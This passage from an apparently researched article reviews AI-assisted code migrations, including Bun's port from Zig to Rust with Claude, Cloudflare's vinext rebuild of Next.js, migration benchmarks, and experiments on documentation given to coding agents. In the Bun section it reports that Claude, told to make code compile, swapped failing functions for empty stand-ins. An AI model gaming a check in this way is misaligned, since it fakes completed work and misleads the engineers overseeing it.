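The year and a half is also an estimate, and such estimates can be very rough. The software company Asana removed Enzyme in two weeks with OpenAI's Codex agent for about $12,000. OpenAI's case study compares this with roughly $6 million for doing the work without Codex. Gergely, in *We need to talk about migrations with AI*, asked the manager responsible where the larger number came from. Asana had multiplied a generous guess at the time per file by more than 3,000 files and an hourly rate. That calculation leaves out how much faster people get with practice,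 and Gergely thinks the result is probably too high.

### Bun, from Zig to Rust

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives the most detailed account of defects. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. In May 2026 its creator used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to port its 535,496 lines from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025, so the report isn't neutral, but it is frank about what went wrong.

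Sumner wanted a port that looked as if a machine had translated it, with idiomatic Rust to come later. In three hours of discussion, he and Claude produced a guide that matched Zig patterns to Rust ones. Up to 64 instances of Claude then worked at once. For every change, one instance wrote the code and two others looked for errors without seeing the writer's reasoning. At one point, when told to make the code compile, Claude replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, so Sumner told the reviewing instances to reject such workarounds.

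The reviewers caught some semantic errors. In one case, the Rust code compiled without errors but passed memory to a library that would close it later. Rust would have freed that memory at the end of the block, before the library had finished with it.

Bun's tests are written in TypeScript and run against the finished program, so the same tests could check both versions. They contain over a million assertions on some platforms. Sumner merged the port once all the tests passed, with none skipped or deleted.

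Even so, users and developers found 19 regressions by July. Most came from code that was, in Sumner's words, "syntactically identical in both languages but semantically different". One involved a line that both added a file to a list and checked the result. Simplified, it looked like this:

```
assert(insertStale(file) == index);          // Zig
debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == index);  // Rust
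```

Zig runs the expression in brackets in every build, but Rust removes the whole line from the version that users receive. As a result, the file never got onto the list, and Bun's development server sometimes failed to update a page after an edit.

Another mistake was in a line that converted bytes of text into 16-bit units. Bun's own Zig helper ignored a leftover byte at the end, but the Rust function that replaced it stops the program if there is one. A third mistake made `bun update` print the package name `oxfmt` as `oxfmtr`, because the Rust version processed colour codes after inserting the name, while the Zig version had processed them before.

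Some of the regressions had a simpler cause. The port still had a temporary value of 64 where the Zig code used 2,048, which cut the number of file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272.

This is the best evidence from real use for the claim that models carry over the look of code without its rules, although the migration was between languages rather than frameworks. The model probably knew what `debug_assert!` does, because the rule is basic Rust and the model had written hundreds of thousands of lines of it, but didn't apply the rule where the two lines looked alike. Nobody tested this explanation by asking the model.

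Nineteen regressions is about one for every 28,000 lines of the original Zig code. The true number is higher by an unknown amount, since most users didn't have the port yet. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) announced the first stable version of the port on 20 August. *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, a complaint by long-time user Piirainen, lists repeated delays after a promised date of 7 July and more than 5,000 open pull requests (proposed changes awaiting a decision). The delays may have had other causes, because the release also contained many new features. Sumner reports that the new version fixes 128 bugs present in the last Zig version.

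### Rebuilding Next.js underneath its applications

In February 2026 an engineering manager at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, used Claude to reimplement Next.js, the most widely used React framework, on top of the build tool Vite. Faulkner reports in *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week* that the new framework, vinext, cost about $1,100 and covers 94% of Next.js's API. Next.js applications should run on vinext unchanged, so the model had to reproduce Next.js's semantics.

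Faulkner writes that the model knew Next.js well because its training data was full of documentation and tutorials, and that Next.js's own tests supplied a specification to check against. The model still produced code that "seemed right but didn't match actual Next.js behavior", and Faulkner had to correct it regularly. The 94% measures how much of the API is present, so some of it may still behave differently.

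Security researchers soon found differences. Hacktron's *vinext* (2026) lists 24 problems that a person confirmed, some of which it rated negligible. Posting as rauchg, the chief executive of Vercel, which makes Next.js, announced seven problems, two of them critical. Hacktron sells security testing and Vercel competes with Cloudflare, so both had reasons to publicise the faults. But Hacktron published the faulty code and steps to reproduce the main problems, and the problems it reported were later fixed.

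Three of Hacktron's findings have quite different causes:

- **A rule that nobody had written down.** If a request carries a user's login details, Next.js doesn't share the stored response with other users. According to Hacktron, the rule is missing from both the documentation and the tests. vinext told requests apart only by address, method and body, so the first user's profile could go to everyone.
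- **A wrong default.** Next.js applications often check logins in middleware, code that runs before a request reaches its page. By default it runs for every address. In vinext it skipped every address beginning with `/api`, which left the data there unprotected.
- **A situation the tests never created.** On Cloudflare's servers, vinext kept the details of all current requests in one shared place. Two simultaneous requests could mix, and one user could receive another's session. The tests sent one request at a time.

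The model couldn't have recalled the unwritten rule from documentation, but it could have checked Next.js's source code, which Faulkner saw it read while looking for bugs. Lack of knowledge explains the middleware fault less well, because the addresses vinext skipped resemble an example exclusion list in Next.js's documentation. The model may have treated that common example as the default.

Cloudflare continued developing vinext despite the faults. In May, it reported in *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* (2026) that vinext did not have a new group of flaws found in React and Next.js. In September, it announced version 1.0 in *Next.js applications, powered by Vite* (2026) and described it as ready for production.

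### Why the benchmarks give lower rates

Google's 74% and Airbnb's 97% are compatible with the single-digit and low double-digit rates in ScarfBench and SWE Refactor Bench, partly because the companies' migrations were so repetitive. Google's developers made the same kind of change for 39 IDs, and Airbnb's engineers made the same conversion thousands of times. Uber's move of 600,000 unit tests from JUnit 4 to JUnit 5, which Gergely also describes, was similarly repetitive. When a prompt fails on ten files, engineers can correct it and then convert hundreds more with it, whereas an agent in ScarfBench works on each application only once.

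The companies' models also got far more help from the surrounding code. Airbnb's prompts contained finished examples, and Bun's agents, unlike those in SWE Refactor Bench, could run the tests that decided whether the port was acceptable. Bun's port cost about 31 cents per line at list prices, over a hundred times what the ScarfBench runs cost for a small application. Gergely writes in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that such a port needs an engineer who knows the codebase very well and a very strong test suite.

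The two groups also measure success differently. In Google's largest migration, the model made 71.8% of the edits and people made the rest. Under SWE Refactor Bench's all-or-nothing scoring, the same model working alone would probably have scored zero. Bun passed its full test suite, but an agent looking for differences might well have found one of the 19 regressions.

Companies can also limit the damage from errors that get past every check. According to Lovable (2026), whose product builds web applications, agents did most of the work of moving its own site from Next.js to TanStack Start, another framework. The move took six months, during which the site grew from 350,000 to over 850,000 lines of code. Both versions ran side by side, and a program sent a chosen share of visitors to the new one, one group of pages at a time. Lovable reports one incident, which lasted 11 minutes. That is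 a good result for a site with 42 million monthly visitors, but it doesn't account for any smaller changes in behaviour that went unnoticed.

All of these rates look better than those of a typical attempt, because engineers pick tasks that suit the model and companies have little reason to publish migrations they abandoned. Faulkner, for example, mentions Cloudflare's earlier failed attempt to rebuild Next.js only in the announcement of the one that worked.

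## Experiments that give the model what it lacked

Airbnb's engineers got better conversions from the same model by putting more of the project into its prompt. Adding to the prompt in this way can also help show whether a failure came from missing information, but not conclusively. A guide in the prompt may only remind the model of a rule it already knew, which may be why GPT-4o wrote more fixtures after a prompt mentioned them. If the guide omits the rule, the experiment can't show whether the model would have followed it.

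*Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026) reports a test in which an agent had to add a method that followed a rule the code didn't reveal. A weak agent failed all three attempts on each of three codebases, but succeeded every time when given a description of the rule. Descriptions that only restated code the agent could already read made no difference. Framework rules seldom allow such a clear test, because models have usually read something about Spring or pytest in training.

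### Migration guides in ScarfBench

Each migration guide in ScarfBench covers one direction, such as Spring to Quarkus, and contains a list of steps and three reference files, which match the old framework's dependencies, settings and code with the new one's. For the comparison runs, Pavuluri and colleagues used a single general prompt for every direction. These are the results for small applications, in percent:

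| Agent | Compiled: no guide | Compiled: guide | Started: no guide | Started: guide | Tests passed: no guide | Tests passed: guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 47 | 93 | 24 | 28 | 12 | 7 |
| Gemini CLI | 17 | 87 | 7 | 61 | 2 | 15 |
| Codex | 27 | 79 | 10 | 52 | 3 | 14 |
| OpenCode | 21 | 72 | 10 | 52 | 6 | 14 |
| Qwen CLI | 22 | 74 | 13 | 36 | 5 | 11 |

All five agents compiled far more applications with a guide. Claude Code gained 22 points even if its true figure is the 69% that the breakdown by direction implies. Many build failures came from a missing plugin or a library version that didn't exist. A reference file can supply that sort of fact, so these failures were most likely due to a lack of information.

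The runs differed in more than the information agents received, though, because only the general prompt, used without guides, required agents to run and test the application. Some of the gain in compiling may therefore come from the guides' focus on a successful build. The extra testing work probably also explains why the runs without guides cost about $3,480 in total, compared with $1,480 for those with guides.

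Claude Code passed 12% of tests without guides and 7% with them. Almost all of the loss came from applications that started in Jakarta EE, where its pass rate fell from 12% to 2% on moves to Spring and from 15% to 2% on moves to Quarkus. Between Spring and Quarkus, its results hardly changed (18% to 19% one way and 23% to 21% the other). The runs with guides seem to have had a specific fault in the moves from Jakarta EE, possibly the wrong port, so the overall drop may not be evidence that guides do harm.

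The other four agents passed more tests with guides, mainly because more of their applications started. The applications that started don't seem to have behaved any better. Dividing the share of tests passed by the share of applications started gives 25% to 31% with guides and 29% to 60% without. This measure is rough, since applications have different numbers of tests and the applications that start only with a guide may be harder.

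So the guides fixed many build failures but left most behavioural failures in place. Pavuluri and colleagues don't report whether the guides contained the rules behind the remaining failures, so the result doesn't show that the agents knew those rules and failed to apply them. Some failures, such as pages that an agent never carried over, were outside what any guide to Spring could have covered.

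### Putting the library's changes in the prompt

Rosenfeld, Kerr and Lundin (2025) came closer to a controlled comparison in *What a Diff Makes*. Their tool, AIMigrate, gives the model one file from the project that needs upgrading and a diff, which lists the lines that differ between two versions of the library. They compared this with a prompt containing the library's code and with one containing only the library's name and version numbers.

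They tried the three prompts on three projects, with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1:

- TyphoidSim, which simulates the spread of typhoid and uses Starsim, a little-known framework for modelling diseases
- tutorials for Parcels, a library that tracks particles in ocean currents
- BriefGPT, an application for summarising documents that uses LangChain, a popular framework for building on language models

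The migrated code did badly in every condition, and no combination averaged more than 2.2 passing tests. One syntax error was enough to fail all the tests for a project, so the relative results are more informative. For TyphoidSim and Parcels, the models generally did better when given the library's code or diff. For BriefGPT, they did best when given only the library's name and versions.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also asked GPT-4o-mini about the libraries. It described LangChain in detail and recognised Parcels, although its training data probably didn't include the new version. It couldn't describe Starsim accurately. The extra material therefore helped where the knowledge was missing, as one would expect if missing information caused the failures, but the evidence is three projects with very low scores. A line-by-line comparison also slightly favoured the diff for BriefGPT.

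Rosenfeld and colleagues then used AIMigrate for the actual upgrade of TyphoidSim. The new version of Starsim made units of time explicit, so a bare number in the old code often needed a unit. AIMigrate found 144 (65%) of the 220 places that needed a change in its first run and 140 in its second. The two runs together found 176 (80%), and later runs added little.

These numbers imply that the second run found 32 places that the first had missed. Both runs used the same method and worked from the same library changes, so missing information can't explain the misses. The model could use the diff to find these places but didn't do so reliably.

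The first run also wrote 104 of the changes (47%) exactly as they appear in the finished code, and four runs together wrote 131 (59%). The standard was strict, because a difference in spacing or in a comment counted as an error. But it also favoured the tool. A TyphoidSim maintainer made the finished code by merging the output of four AIMigrate runs and editing the result, so some of the model's wording became the correct answer.

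### Giving the model less to read

A model can also do better with less information. Kang, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Pig*, built a tool that replaces one Python library with another by splitting the job into single calls. It works in four steps:

1. For each call to the old library, it cuts out the lines that affect the call or use its result.
2. It prompts the model to migrate only that call. The prompt includes instructions aimed at common mistakes, such as leaving out lines, and names up to three functions in the new library that resemble the old one.
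3. It finds the migrated call in the model's answer.
4. It puts that call back into the original file and repairs variable names and imports, so that the model's other edits don't reach the program.

Kang and colleagues tested this on 364 calls in 69 files, and compared it with the prompt that Islam and colleagues had used on whole files. These are the numbers of correct calls for four of the seven models:

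| Model | Whole file | Pig | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 81 | 165 | 104% |
| Qwen3 32B | 115 | 213 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 154 | 212 | 38% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 221 | 243 | 10% |

The average gain across all seven models was 53.5%, and very little of it came from giving them information about the new library. Adding the suggested functions to prompts that already contained sliced code raised the number of correct calls by 6.2%, while the automatic repairs afterwards contributed much more. The models must therefore have been able to produce many of the right calls already, but got them wrong when they had to rewrite a whole file.

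The experiment's context limit weakens this conclusion. Kang and colleagues gave the models 4,096 tokens for the prompt and answer combined, and they picked the files with the most calls to migrate, so some of the longer files may not have fitted. If so, slicing would have helped by getting around this limit, which is unrelated to how models handle long files.

Memorised commits probably don't explain the results. Kang and colleagues collected 81 more calls from changes that developers made after April 2025, later than the training cutoff of every model in the study. On average the models got 41 right with the whole-file prompt and 57 with Pig.

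Some failures remained even when the prompt contained the right answer. In one case, a program had to move to a different library for OAuth, a standard for logging in through another service:

```python
c.set_verifier(v)   # old library, and the model's answer
c.verifier = v      # new library
```

The prompt listed the correct name, `verifier`, as a candidate, but the model kept the old method name, which the new library doesn't have. This mistake can't come from a lack of information. However, the prompt also included a warning that the candidates might be wrong, so the model had some reason to keep its own guess. Similarly, PrEx found that small models often ignored invented rules.

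### Turning a model's knowledge into rules

Another way to find out what a model knows about two libraries is to give it only their names. *SPELL* (Ramos, Gamboa et al., 2026) did this with GPT-4o-mini and ten pairs of Python libraries. For each pair, the model invented 100 small tasks that either library could handle, wrote programs for them with the old library, wrote tests, and migrated the programs to the new library. The researchers kept an example only if both versions passed the same tests and the tests ran at least 60% of the code in each, which left 870 examples.

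In the second stage, an agent using GPT-4.1 tried to turn each example into a script for PolyglotPiranha, a tool from Uber that rewrites code by fixed rules. A rule consists of a pattern to look for and a replacement, so it can be applied to other programs without a language model. The results for six of the pairs show how much the outcome depended on the libraries:

| Old and new library | Tasks with a working program, of 100 | Tasks migrated | Scripts that worked |
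|---|---|---|---|
| json to orjson | 96 | 96 | 97% |
| requests to httpx | 64 | 60 | 77% |
| lxml to BeautifulSoup | 59 | 23 | 59% |
| cryptography to pycryptodome | 72 | 52 | 48% |
| argparse to click | 74 | 72 | 44% |
| pandas to polars | 58 | 2 | none attempted |

Across the nine pairs that produced examples, 61.6% of the attempts gave a correct script. The scripts also migrated 491 of 774 other programs that the model had written for the same tasks.

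This is good evidence that models have real knowledge of migration. The prompts contained no documentation and no examples of migrated code, so the model must have learned in training which calls correspond. It had to produce code that ran, and the scripts worked on programs other than the ones they came from. Not every failure shows a gap in knowledge. For pandas and polars, two libraries for working with tables of data, the generated tests relied on pandas' own data structures, which a correct polars program wouldn't use.

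What the examples show about framework semantics is less clear, because the tests came from the same model as the code. Ramos and colleagues illustrate their method with a function that encrypts a document. Simplified, it looks like this before and after migration:

```python
# cryptography
cipher = Fernet(key)
encrypted = cipher.encrypt(document.encode())

# pycryptodome
cipher = AES.new(key, AES.MODE_CBC)
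encrypted = cipher.iv + cipher.encrypt(pad(document.encode(), AES.block_size))
```

Fernet also signs the message, so decryption fails if anyone has altered it, but the second version has no signature. Both versions will pass a test that encrypts a document, decrypts it and compares the result with the original, although the migration has removed a security feature that was never written out in the old code.

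Ramos and colleagues also kept only the successes from up to 2,500 attempted migrations for each pair of libraries, so their results show that the model can produce correct migrations but not how often it does.

The scripts had mixed results on 18 real projects. In ten, every test that passed before the migration still passed after it. In pywbem, the number of passing tests fell from 2,499 to zero, and in qutip from 1,585 to 147. Ramos and colleagues left the old libraries installed because the scripts usually didn't cover every call, so a project could pass all its tests while only partly migrated.

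*Code Transformation Rule Synthesis using LLMs* (Allain, Blot and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.4, on a related task. The model was shown code before and after a developer's change and asked for a rule that would make the same change. This is weaker evidence of what the model knows about the libraries, because the example already contains the new calls. It tests whether the model can see which parts of a change are general.

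Their data included 605 changes in which Python developers had replaced a library. Depending on the rule language, GPT-5.4's rules reproduced the developers' code in 40% to 58% of the cases where the rule ran, or 40% to 47% if rules that didn't run count as failures. The measure is strict, since correct code that differs from the developer's counts as wrong.

Allain and colleagues conclude that adding retrieved examples of rules to the prompt made the results worse, probably because many of the examples weren't relevant. But their figures are mixed. With one rule language, retrieval lowered GPT-5.4's match rate from 50% to 46% on the Python changes, but raised it from 46% to 60% on a set of 45 upgrades from Java 8 to Java 11.

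### Documentation that agents don't open

Companies that make frameworks care about this question because coding agents keep writing code for old versions. Two common ways to supply agents with documentation are skills and `AGENTS.md` files. A skill is a folder of instructions that an agent opens when it judges them relevant, while an `AGENTS.md` file is included in the agent's prompt at every step.

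Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* compares two ways of giving an agent documentation for features that were new in Next.js 16. With an index of the documentation in `AGENTS.md`, the agent passed every test. With a skill and explicit instructions to use it, the agent passed at most 79%. With the skill but no instructions, it did no better than with no documentation. Atopia Wiki's summary of the post, *AGENTS.md Outperforms Skills in Agent Evals*, puts the pass rate without documentation at 53% and adds that agents not told to use the skill never opened it in 56% of cases.

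The index took up only eight kilobytes. According to The Decoder's *A simple text file beats complex skill systems for AI coding agents*, it listed where to find each document without including the full text. The agent could therefore follow the new rules once it had them, and its failures without documentation were mostly due to missing information. But when the agent left the skill unopened, the information was already on disk. It lacked the rule only because it didn't recognise that it needed to look, as probably happened with Gin's source code in SWE Refactor Bench.

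Since version 16.2, new Next.js projects have included an `AGENTS.md` file by default. Under the heading "This is NOT the Next.js you know", it warns that the framework may differ from the agent's training data and directs the agent to the bundled guides. The notice, which Next.js publishes in its documentation, contains no rules of its own and is meant to stop the agent from relying on what it learned in training.

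Agents seem to need prompting to consult API documentation. Gao (2026), in *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, examined 557 real coding sessions and found that agents read or wrote documentation 3,033 times. Only 1.3% of these cases involved API references, compared with 60.5% for instruction files and the agents' own notes. Agents may instead learn about an API by reading its source code or running it.

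Two other results show large gains from current documentation. LangChain, the company behind the framework of that name, reports that Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 passed 25% of basic tasks involving the company's frameworks without skills and 95% with them. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), the documentation service Context7 raised Claude Sonnet's score on writing code for evaluation frameworks from 20% to 65%. The documentation showed the correct formats and which classes to inherit from.

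LangChain's result seems to contradict AIMigrate, where the models upgraded LangChain code best when given no help. The versions may explain the difference, because BriefGPT needed features that had been public for some time, while LangChain's skills cover newer functions that may be rare or absent in Sonnet 4.6's training data.

Vendors' figures probably overstate the benefit. LangChain's *Evaluating Skills* describes choosing tasks, writing skills that help with them, and then comparing results with and without the skills. Skills written for a known set of tasks will naturally cover what those tasks need. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports that the gains shrink steadily as conditions become more realistic and almost disappear in the hardest settings.

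A guide also adds little if the model already knows the rules. Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* recommends running a skill's tests without the skill, since a model that passes them no longer needs it. *Evaluating Agent Skills for Version-Specific Plugin Migration* (2026) tested a skill for upgrading plugins on 16 tasks in which agents gave migration advice but nobody ran the resulting code. The average score was already 93.83 without the skill and rose to 98.75 with it, and most of the gain came from one task.

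The grading in that study was also unreliable. When judges from two other model families graded the same reports, the gain was 10.63 and 6.09 points instead of 4.92. One report received full credit even though its check for whether a path lies inside a given directory wrongly accepted the parent directory.
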